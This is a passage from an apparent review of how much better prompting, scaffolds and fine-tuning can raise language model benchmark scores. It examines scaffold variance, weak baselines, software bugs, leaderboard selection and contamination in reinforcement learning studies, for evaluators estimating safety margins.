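The factor of 4 is only an illustration, and some omissions make the pooled figure too low. Many of the numbers are lower bounds. Scaffolds that let a model do something it otherwise couldn't, such as operate laboratory equipment, have no compute-equivalent gain, because no amount of training would bring a bare model to the same score. Most entries also describe a single enhancement, although people can combine several.

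The survey establishes that methods that use little compute have sometimes produced very large gains. Minerva beat a model 67 times its size on two difficult tests, and unpublished failures elsewhere don't change that. The claim that "most" enhancements are worth more than a factor of five is much weaker, because it depends on which enhancements are counted, and the survey counted published successes. The first finding is more useful to an evaluator worried about the best that outsiders might achieve.

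The AI Security Institute's range of five to twenty times does not show this distinction. It makes twenty times look like the maximum, although some methods exceeded it, and it omits the tests on which those same methods had no effect.

An evaluator also cannot add a compute factor directly to a test score. A fivefold gain corresponds to 0.7 × s points, where s is the number of points per tenfold increase in compute. That is about 10 points on a test where s is 15 and 3.5 points where s is 5. The safety margin therefore depends on s, which the evaluator has to estimate for the new test.

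### The best of many scaffolds

Comparing scores on a single benchmark avoids the conversion. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages. It solved about 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold they knew of solved 62.2% with the same model, so better elicitation appeared to add about 29 percentage points.

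The higher figure, from a system by the company CodeStory, is the top score among many entries. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) counted 15 entries that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone by July 2025, or 17 according to its text. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists nine leaderboard entries from before the forecast whose names identify this model, with scores from 33.6% to 60.2%. With CodeStory's entry added, the median is about 51%. The median scaffold therefore beat the simple one by about 18 points, compared with 29 for the best scaffold.

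Luck explains little of the difference. With 500 tasks, the sampling error at this score is about 2 points, so the top scorer among ten equally good scaffolds would come out only about 3 points too high. A change in the model may account for more. Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 without changing its name, and the entry at 33.6% dates from June. The median is also affected by selection, since it includes only scaffolds that somebody thought worth submitting. Companies submitted 65 of the 99 leaderboard entries made by July 2025, and a company with a coding product to sell has little reason to publicise a poor result.

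Pimpale and colleagues used both kinds of score to forecast results for January 2026. They predicted 54% for models with little elicitation, which was too low, and 87% for models with the best available scaffolds, which was too high. Sonar's agent had the highest score in December 2025, at 79.2%. With the same model, mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code, reached 76.8%, or 74.4% when the model did less reasoning. The gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds was therefore 2 to 5 points, compared with the 33 they had forecast. They had warned that their method ignored new models that reason at length before answering, which probably explains much of the error in the lower forecast. An evaluator who had added Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 29 points to the simple scaffold's score would have predicted more than 100%.

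Their forecasts for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, were closer together, at 55% with little elicitation and 66% with more. They attributed the smaller gap to the much lower effort that had gone into eliciting performance on Cybench. If they are right, the difference between the 33-point and 11-point gaps reflects how many people had worked on each benchmark more than how much ability was hidden. Evaluators who use the Cybench gap to estimate how much scores could still rise with better elicitation could set too low a margin for hacking, one of the abilities that most concern them.

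### Newer reviews

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, pooled leaderboard results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. For 20 models with results from at least three scaffolds, the median difference between a model's highest and lowest scores was 13.6 points, and 14 of the models varied by at least 10. The gap between scaffolds has therefore not closed everywhere. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model than the one that scored 76.8% with a minimal scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, ranged from 58.0% to 76.4% across scaffolds on Terminal-Bench.

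A range is larger than the gain an evaluator should expect from switching scaffolds. If scores are spread evenly around the middle, the best scaffold beats the middle one by about half the range, or 7 points for the median model. Ranges also grow with the number of scaffolds tried. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected range is 1.7 standard deviations with three scaffolds and 3.1 with ten. According to the survey, the leaderboard entries may also differ in prompts, versions and budgets, so the scaffold may not account for the whole difference.

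*Not Every Input Needs Everything*, a much larger review, tests directly for publication bias. It covers 2,289 studies of routing (deciding which parts of a model, which of several models or which agents should handle an input). About half of the studies concern the internal design of models, which is not elicitation. The rest are closer to elicitation, especially the 314 on dividing tasks among agents.

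Among studies that reported an effect on quality, 78.8% of those in named journals or conferences found an improvement, compared with 73.5% of preprints. After adjustment for the type of routing and the year, the odds of reporting better quality were 1.33 times as high in named venues (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.63). Savings in compute or time showed no such difference. A preference among reviewers for papers with quality gains would explain this pattern, but better research might also be both more successful and easier to publish.

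A difference of about 5 points is modest. Nearly three-quarters of the preprints already reported better quality, so journals and conferences can't be responsible for most of the positive results. If selection produced many of them, it happened earlier, when researchers decided which methods to pursue, which baselines to use and which results to write up. The review found some signs of this. About 22% of all studies reported an effect on quality but none on compute or time, while only 2% did the reverse. But nearly half described at least one worse or mixed outcome, so researchers often publish disappointing results alongside good ones.

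The reviewers could not estimate how much selection inflates the size of a gain. The studies used such different benchmarks, metrics and baselines that averaging their effects would have been meaningless, so the reviewers recorded only whether each result was better or worse. Without comparable effect sizes, they also could not use a funnel plot, a standard check in medicine that plots effect sizes against the precision of each study to detect whether small studies with weak results are missing. The reviewers rated 38% of the studies that made an empirical comparison as having a high risk of bias, and only 25% gave repeated runs or error ranges for their main results.

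## Reported gains measured again with better baselines and more runs

Pooled reviews rely on published scores, but checking whether a gain is real requires running the models again with a fair baseline and enough repetitions. Researchers have mostly done this for small language models that scored higher on mathematics tests after further training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions, often from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and usually a program rewards those with the correct final answer. Either method counts as elicitation when it brings out an ability the model already had, although imitating a stronger model can also teach new skills.

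### Twenty runs of the same test

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, began by measuring how much a model's score varies when only the random seed changes. They ran nine open-weight models 20 times each on three mathematics tests. Three had 7 billion parameters and six had about 1.5 billion. The six smaller models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and five versions of it that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning.

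One more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points on AIME'24, which has 30 competition questions, and by 2.5 points on AMC'23, which has 40. The third test, MATH500, has 500 questions.

Hochlehnert and colleagues report a standard deviation between runs of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs. If a model's answers to different questions are independent, the true standard deviation on a 30-question test cannot exceed 9.1 points. In their later tests, most standard deviations on AIME'24 were between 3 and 7 points. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the best and worst of 20 runs would typically be 15 points apart.

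Even if a model's score has a standard deviation of only 5 points across runs, testing it once before training and once after is unreliable. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a useless method would appear to add at least 7 points about one time in six. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, developers of recent reasoning models had averaged anywhere from 1 to 64 runs for their AIME'24 scores.

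Sampling settings also affect accuracy. A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, at random from the likely continuations, and a setting called temperature controls how often it chooses a less likely one. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely continuations, moved it by up to 8. Higher temperatures tended to give better peak accuracy but less stable scores.

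Hardware also affected scores. When the team ran the same models on five computer clusters, AIME'24 scores varied by up to 8 points for an OpenRS model and 6 points for a larger DeepSeek model. Chance may explain about half of this variation, since five averages of ten runs each would typically span about 4 points even on identical hardware. Switching between two evaluation programs changed one model's score by 4.5 points and left another's the same, but each score was averaged over only three runs.

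### Claimed gains after repeated runs

The team then tested published models in the same setup, using the best sampling settings for each model. They averaged ten runs on the short tests and three on the longer ones. The table shows how many points each reinforcement learning model gained over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the model its developers started from. AIME'25 is the following year's version of AIME'24, and OlympiadBench is a longer set of competition problems.

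| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | AMC'23 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRS1 | +0.2 | −1.0 | +3.5 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| OpenRS2 | +2.6 | +0.4 | +1.5 | −0.8 | +1.3 |
| OpenRS3 | +1.0 | +2.4 | −2.3 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| II-Thought | +3.3 | +1.7 | +8.0 | +1.7 | +2.5 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 | +4.7 | +7.3 | +3.0 | +4.1 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +8.0 | +4.7 | +2.9 | +3.1 |

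The OpenRS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench. In the new tests, none of their three models gained more than 3.5 points on any of these benchmarks. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap, because the developers averaged 32 runs on AIME'24. A difference in the baseline, settings or hardware is more plausible.

Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly, but FastCuRL gained more than DeepScaleR on three of the five tests and more than half as much on AIME'25. They also pointed out that the reported improvements fall within the range of scores that the starting model gets from run to run. That is a good reason to distrust a gain measured in one run, but a ten-run average has only about a third of the random error. They classed STILL-3 as showing no significant improvement, although its gain of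 6.0 points on AIME'24 is 2.6 standard errors above zero. More runs don't reduce the error from the choice of 30 questions, however, and STILL-3 gained only 1.7 points on AIME'25.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) later retested STILL-3 in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They measured about 31.5% on AIME'24, 7.9 points below the 39.3% its developers had reported. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 34.7%. For Polaris-7B, another reinforcement learning model, the new score was 6.1 points below the reported one. Tu and colleagues warn that such gaps can reflect differences in metrics and settings as well as differences between models.

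Some papers give the trained model several tries per question and count the question as solved if any answer is correct, but give the starting model fewer tries. If tries are independent, a model with a 30% chance of solving each question in one try has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five. Tu and colleagues found that several widely cited gains shrank or disappeared when both models got the same number of tries. They still consider reinforcement learning effective where a program can check the answers.

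A model can also get more questions right by leaving fewer unanswered. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 unanswered, while a reinforcement learning model of the same size left 103. On the questions both models answered, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was right 12.5% of the time and the reinforcement learning model 10.0%. A test that counts correct answers and ignores wrong ones could therefore show an improvement for a model that only guessed more often.

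### Which gains survived

Reinforcement learning did better on base models, which have had little training in following instructions. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that one such method, Oat-Zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500 and from 29.0% to 43.8% on OlympiadBench, but added only 0.1 points on AIME'25. The developer's own instruction-following version of the model scored 82.9% on MATH500, so an evaluator who started from that version would have had little to gain from Oat-Zero on this test.

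Open Reasoner Zero was the exception. It scored 83.9% on MATH500, compared with 77.1% for the instruction-following model of the same size, and 15.7% on AIME'25, compared with 7.3%. It scored 3.3 points lower on Minerva, a set of university science problems, though Hochlehnert and colleagues describe it as consistently better across all the benchmarks.

Gains from supervised fine-tuning held up best when measured again. OpenThinker, a model fine-tuned on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, scored 30.5% on AIME'24, up from 12.3% for the model it started from. On the newer AIME'25, the score rose from 7.3% to 26.0%. But because OpenThinker learned from a stronger model, some of its gain may be new skill rather than ability the original model already had but didn't show.

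OpenThinker2 scored 53.0% on AIME'24, well above its predecessor, OpenThinker, but it did worse than OpenThinker on MATH500 (81.6%, down from 88.3%) and OlympiadBench (46.9%, down from 55.6%). Its developers had not reported scores on the benchmarks where it declined. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that the choice of training data favoured the benchmarks in the announcement.

### Wrong answer formats and sampling settings

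A model can solve a problem and still receive no credit if the scoring program doesn't recognise the form of its answer. Suppose a model solves 65 out of 100 problems but writes 15 of those answers in an unrecognised form. Its score is 50%. Reinforcement learning rewards only the correct answers that the program recognises, so the model soon learns the required form. Its score rises to 65% even if it can't solve any additional problems. A clearer instruction or a few worked examples in the prompt might have produced the same gain.

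Other settings can have similar effects. If the evaluator limits the length of answers, the starting model may run out of space before giving its final answer, while training under the same limit can teach it to finish within it. A poor temperature setting can also lower the starting model's score, and may affect the trained model less.

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) looked for these problems in seven popular reinforcement learning papers. They compared the score each paper reported before training with the model developer's official figures or with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues, and ran no new tests themselves. In most of the papers, the starting score was too low for them to tell how much the training had helped. In quite a few, the trained model scored below what the original model scored when properly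 tested.

*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. It gave the model's starting score on MATH500 as about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Two other groups' papers, *SimpleRL-Zoo* and *Absolute Zero*, reported 63.6% and 64.8% for the same model. The last column of the table shows the gains recalculated from a starting score of 64.3%.

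| What the training rewarded | Reported gain (points) | Gain from the higher baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | about 14 |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 26.5 | about 11 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | about 9 |
| Correct answers to a single problem | 24.4 | about 9 |
| Random choice | 21.4 | about 6 |
| Answers in the right format | 16.4 | about 1 |

The low baseline also made good and bad methods look more alike. The reported gain from random rewards was 74% of the gain from correct ones. Subtracting the same 15 points from both lowers that figure to about 45%. The remaining gain from random rewards may be due more to memorised answers.

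*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported an even larger improvement from training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on a single mathematics problem. The model's MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the starting model at 51.7%, which would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9. Their figure is uncertain by about 3 points because they did only three runs and the scores varied considerably.

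Wang and colleagues acknowledge that correcting the answer format may account for most of the improvement from some training examples, and for a similarly large part of the improvement from their full training set. But they maintain that their best examples produce gains beyond format correction. In another experiment, they rewarded the model only for varying its output, not for correct answers, which raised its MATH500 score by 27.4 points.

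Details of the other five papers come second-hand from Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the analysis. It attributes two of the low baselines to temperatures of 0 or 0.1. In a third paper, on rewarding a model's confidence, the starting model had failed to follow the answer format of a school mathematics test. When it used a more common format, it scored higher than the trained model. In a fourth, the trained model did no better than the starting model had done in official tests with worked examples in the prompt. The last paper's starting score was also low, which the summary tentatively attributes to a difference in temperature or prompt. Chandak and colleagues describe their explanations as guesses.

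A more basic objection is that the analysis compares scores from different setups. If the better setup had also raised the trained models' scores by 15 points, the gains would be as large as the papers reported. Chandak and colleagues could not check this because, as far as they knew, the papers' authors had not released the trained models.

Oat-Zero provides a rough check on the recalculated gains, because Hochlehnert and colleagues tested it and its starting models in the same setup. On MATH500, it added 21.8 points to the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15.1 to the 7-billion-parameter one. These are close to the recalculated gains of 21.9 points for training on one example and about 14 for training on correct answers in *Spurious Rewards*. Oat-Zero is a different method, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the recalculated gains are roughly right and well above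 zero.

### Software bugs in the baseline

Bugs in training software can weaken a baseline even when its settings are chosen carefully. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) studied papers claiming that new "mixed-policy" methods, which combine supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL), improve on the standard procedure of SFT followed by RL. Limozin and colleagues found two bugs that had weakened the SFT used as a baseline.

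The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training program. To save memory, training software often splits a batch of examples into smaller pieces, works out how each piece should change the model, and applies the total. When DeepSpeed moved part of this work from the graphics processor to the main processor, it used only the first piece. The bug dated from September 2024 and affected several other programs that rely on DeepSpeed.

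The second bug was in OpenRLHF, which calculated an average for each piece and then averaged those averages. If one piece had 100 words of solutions and another had 900, each word in the shorter piece counted nine times as much as a word in the longer one.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times in each configuration. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests and one general knowledge test.

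| Supervised fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| With both bugs | 48.3% |
| OpenRLHF bug fixed | 49.1% |
| DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4% |
| Both bugs fixed | 54.0% |
| Separate program without DeepSpeed | 53.8% |

The last two rows agree closely, which is good evidence that the repairs worked. The mixed-policy methods did not use DeepSpeed, so its bug lowered only the baselines' scores.

One of the new methods, SRFT, had a weak baseline for a different reason. Its developers had used a learning rate one-tenth of that used by the other teams, so each training step changed the model much less. With the other teams' settings, the baseline rose by 5.5 points and SRFT's advantage fell from 7.6 points to 2.1.

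With the bugs fixed, the standard procedure averaged 57.0% on six mathematics tests, 3.8 points above the best of the five mixed-policy methods. With Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, the standard procedure averaged 43.7% on five tests, compared with 21.5% for the best mixed-policy method. SRFT still led by 2.6 points on tests outside mathematics. Mixed-policy training might still improve a properly fine-tuned model, but Limozin and colleagues did not test this. For two of the five methods, they could not confirm that the original baselines had used the faulty software.

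Several teams had used the same training setup, and the developers of one method, Prefix-RFT, had copied their baseline scores from an earlier paper, so a pooled review could count results affected by the same error as independent confirmations. Incentives may also have kept the bugs from being found. Researchers have a strong reason to look for bugs when their new method performs badly, but less reason when a baseline does, because a weak baseline makes the new method look better.

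### An audit from fluid dynamics

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found that 60 of 76 papers (79%) claiming that neural networks beat standard numerical methods at solving fluid flow equations used weak baselines. They counted a baseline as weak if the methods were not compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, or if the standard method was not an efficient one for that equation. The first rule was needed because a standard method can run faster if the user accepts a less accurate answer.

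They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. One paper had reported a neural network about a thousand times faster than its baseline, but the network was only seven times faster than the stronger baseline. Among the 76 papers, those with fair baselines tended to report smaller improvements.

McGreivy and Hakim also estimated how often researchers leave out unfavorable results. They took a random sample of 60 papers on a type of neural network that specialists know to be slower than standard methods. Only 12% of these papers reported the speed comparison anywhere, and 8% mentioned it in the abstract. Among the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard methods, 80% said so in the abstract. The two groups of papers used different methods, so selective reporting may not account for the whole difference, but McGreivy and Hakim could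 not identify another cause.

Neither percentage applies directly to elicitation. Choosing an efficient solver for a fluid equation takes specialist knowledge that many machine-learning researchers lack, whereas language model developers often publish recommended settings. However, McGreivy and Hakim tried to find every paper that met their criteria, so their 79% covers more than just famous or suspicious papers.

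### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Researchers can rarely count unpublished attempts. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted some in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's Arena score. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points would win about 64% of the votes between them.

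"The Leaderboard Illusion" identifies 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models, based on comparisons collected from the site between January and March 2025. It found another 16 on the site's image leaderboard, for a total of 43. Google had tested ten on the main leaderboard, and the team found none from academic laboratories. The site published scores only for models that became publicly available, so a developer could test many variants and release the one with the best score.

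Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of this choice but described the result inconsistently. They give a boost of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one place and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the boost depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It estimated that a developer who tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points.

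Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the real site, submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly objected that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise, but such noise inflates the score when a developer picks the best of several entries. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. The highest of 27 equally good variants would score a little over 20 points too high on average, according to the formula for the best of several noisy runs.

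Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that gap is probably real, and a developer who releases the better version gives users a better model, which LMArena considers a benefit of private testing. LMArena also argues that the error from selection fades after release, because new votes are not subject to the same selection. If a score based on 3,000 votes is 11 points too high, another 3,000 votes would reduce the error to about 5.5 points. This works only if the public version is the one the developer tested, which Singh and colleagues say the site does not guarantee.

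Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and they disclosed that Cohere had submitted models to the leaderboard. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It also promised that if more than ten models had been tested in parallel before release, it would mark the score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. This label would warn readers about an inflated score, but they still would not see the rejected variants' results, which Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish.

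Private variants may be differently trained models rather than attempts to elicit more from the same model, but the arrangement hides the number of failed attempts in the same way.

### Which results get checked

The share of gains that shrink when measured again is not a reliable estimate for published gains in general. Chandak and colleagues chose papers that had attracted 50,000 to more than 500,000 views on the social network X. Such papers may be more likely to contain errors, because errors can make a result surprising and surprising results attract attention. McGreivy and Hakim concentrated on highly cited papers about relatively simple problems for their ten repeated comparisons. Hochlehnert and colleagues could test only models that developers had released, and a team that releases its model may be more careful than one that doesn't.

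Researchers almost never retest failed methods. A wrong temperature or a software bug can make a useful new method look worthless, just as it can weaken a baseline, but then there is usually no published gain to check. Retests therefore uncover many overstated gains but few missed ones.

The work on software bugs may have accidentally uncovered an ability that earlier teams missed. Those teams had used a simplified prompt for Llama-3.1-8B because they found it could not follow the full one. After Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned the model with working software, it followed the full prompt without difficulty. They suggest that faulty training, not a limit of the model, caused the earlier failures.

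A weak baseline is also evidence that skilled researchers can fail to elicit what a model can already do. Wang and colleagues used the official evaluation software for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and got 36.0% on MATH500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues got 51.7% from the same model without training it. An evaluator whose own test gave 36.0% would have missed all 37.6 points up to 73.6%, while one who had already reached 51.7% would have missed 21.9 points. Subtracting the effect of a weak baseline from a published gain is therefore correct only for evaluators who have avoided the same mistake in their own tests.

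## Experiments that separate new ability from memorised answers

An elicitation gain can hold up against a fair baseline and across repeated runs but still not carry over to new tasks. One possible reason is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Contamination can raise the gain as well as the model's score, because a new prompt or light training may make the model better at recalling memorised answers.

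Suppose a model has memorised 40 of the 100 questions in a test. With a bare prompt it recalls 20 of those answers and works out 30 of the other 60, so it scores 50%. After light fine-tuning it recalls 36 and still works out 30, so it scores 66%. The gain is 16 points, but on new questions of the same kind it would be zero.

Contamination can also make a gain look smaller by raising the baseline score. Suppose a model already recalls memorised answers to 40 of a test's 100 questions, and a better scaffold raises the number of other questions it solves from 30 to 42. Its score rises from 70% to 82%, a gain of 12 points. On a test with only new questions, the same scaffold would raise the score from 50% to 70%, a gain of 20 points.

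Recall of memorised answers can inflate the largest reported gain as well as the average, whereas unpublished failures can inflate only the average. An evaluator worried about network intrusion should not widen the safety margin because a model got better at recalling published mathematics answers. Recall would matter, however, if the dangerous task required only published information.

### Gains from random rewards

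In *Spurious Rewards*, training with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, and much of the evidence comes from attempts to explain why. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward signals, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse when trained the same way, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME'25.

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. One proposed explanation for why they can still have a consistent effect is clipping, a rule that limits how far training can move the probability of each word in one round. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a word that starts with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit of 0.68 applies. Training then corrects random changes that lower the probability too far but not those that raise it, so words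 that were already likely become likelier. A word that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the two corrections roughly cancel.

Training with random rewards raises a model's accuracy if its most likely answers are correct. Those answers may be correct because the model memorised them or because it is good at the task. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of clipping and emphasises the model's strength, since a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. It also argues that its training problems do not overlap with the listed data sources of Qwen2.5-Math, but the model may still have memorised the test questions.

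### The partial-question test

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models had memorised questions by giving them only the first part of each one. They counted how often a model reproduced the missing text exactly and how often its continuation contained the correct answer. The table shows the results when models received 60% of each question. The mathematics tests AIME'25 and this version of LiveMathBench appeared after Qwen2.5.

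| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: exact text | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: correct answer | Llama-3.1-8B: exact text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 43.4% | 0% |
| AIME'24 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0% |
| AIME'25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

Given only 40% of each MATH500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 39.2% of the time. When a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", it completed the question with a condition about 2²⁴ and gave the correct answer, 7.

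Llama-3.1-8B answered only 1.6% of the complete MATH500 questions correctly in this setup, so its instruction-following version is a fairer comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With partial questions instead of complete ones, the instruction-following model's accuracy fell from 43.6% to 15.0%, a drop of about two-thirds, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's fell from 72.2% to 53.6%, a drop of about a quarter.

This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained many of the questions. It does not show how much of the model's score on complete questions depends on recall, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised.

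### RandomCalculation

To test training on questions the model could not have memorised, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems. The program combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The dataset, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 five-step problems and 700 ten-step problems, and kept the other 300 of each length for validation.

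Many answers have long decimals, so a reward for exact answers alone would almost never be given. They used a graded reward instead. If the model answers a and the true value is b, the reward is

1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the true value is 200, an answer of 200.4 earns about 0.80 and an answer of 210 earns about 0.48.

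With correct rewards, performance improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards, which gave each answer a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1, made training unstable. They brought at most marginal gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems. Wu and colleagues attribute the five-step gains to the model learning the answer format. Inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, made performance collapse quickly. On MATH500, by contrast, random rewards had clearly raised the same model's accuracy.

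Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination, not strong mathematical ability, explains the gains from random rewards. But besides being new, RandomCalculation differs from MATH500 in that its problems are long sums with awkward decimals and its score measures closeness as well as correctness. Random rewards might have failed on it because the model was bad at this kind of problem.

### New problems that the model could already solve

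In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated novelty from difficulty. They used logic tests whose answers neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could be expected to have memorised. In the partial-question test, neither model family exactly reproduced any question from two of these tests, Operation and Puzzle. Both models often solved Operation problems when given several attempts, but rarely solved Puzzle problems.

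| Reward used in training | Qwen, Operation | Llama, Operation | Qwen, Puzzle | Llama, Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.2% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Correct answers | 82.4% | 76.0% | 16.8% | 15.6% |
| Random | 53.6% | 69.2% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Answer format only | 37.2% | 68.8% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

Random rewards nearly doubled Qwen's score on Operation, without any sign of contamination, but barely changed its score on Puzzle. Training on one randomly chosen logic problem similarly added 33.2 points to Qwen's score on Operation and none on Puzzle. *Mirage or Method?* concludes that such shortcuts work when a model is already good at the task, whereas correct rewards can also help with unfamiliar tasks.

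The Llama result is weaker evidence of latent skill than it looks. Random rewards added 8.8 points on Operation, but rewarding the right answer format added 8.4, so format may account for nearly all of the gain. For Qwen, the gains were 26.4 and 10.0 points, so format would account for a smaller share. The rule also has an exception, since random rewards raised Qwen from 1.5% to 10.2% on SynLogic, a set of puzzles on which it initially did poorly.

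### Looking for recall inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal workings of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with spurious rewards. It focused on questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and treated these as leaked.

When Yan and colleagues restored the original weights in part of three middle layers of the trained model, its accuracy on the leaked MATH500 questions fell from 98% to 86%, but its accuracy on LiveMathBench did not change. They argue that these layers trigger the recall of memorised answers and that later layers adapt to the signal from them.

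The original model already scored 78% on the leaked questions, so training added 20 points and restoring the layers removed 12 of them. A score of 78% is surprisingly high for questions selected because the model had failed them. Different settings in the two tests could explain this, and so could chance. A model that answers a question correctly two-thirds of the time can easily fail in one run and succeed in the next, so selecting questions that changed from wrong to right picks up lucky answers as well as recalled ones.

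In another experiment, they built a detector that recognises leaked questions from activity in layer 19. When it fired, they halved the activity of 50 neurons in that layer. The detector fired on 79 of 128 newly correct MATH500 answers, and 19 of the 128 became wrong. Those 19 answers are worth 3.8 points on the full test, while all 128 are worth 25.6. The 3.8-point figure probably understates the gain from recall, because halving the neurons' activity weakens the mechanism without removing it. The detector never fired on AIME'25 or LiveMathBench.

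Spurious rewards brought a small gain on LiveMathBench. Performance improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and Yan and colleagues tentatively attribute this to answer format and latent ability.

### Random rewards as a probe of ability

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so if they improve a model, the size of the improvement may indicate how much ability it already had. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this idea on OLMo-2, whose developers released copies saved at many points during its training. They trained each copy on newly generated arithmetic word problems, with either correct or random rewards.

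An early copy of the model barely improved with either correct or random rewards. A copy from the end of pre-training, the main stage of learning from a very large body of text, started at 2.5%. Correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. Developers then train the model on a smaller, selected mixture that includes more task-focused data. A copy from soon after this stage began scored 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

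The runs behind that average varied widely. Four of the eight ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the others gained little or nothing. Across twelve copies from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three gained more than 10 points.

Mao and colleagues also trained two copies on the same answers with the same random rewards, so neither had better training material. When both trained on answers written by the earlier copy, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, while the earlier copy gained 0.6. The later copy's best run reached 80.0%, so reporting only that run would show a gain of 66.5 points. Choosing the best run by its test score also reintroduces information about the correct answers, which the random rewards were meant to exclude.

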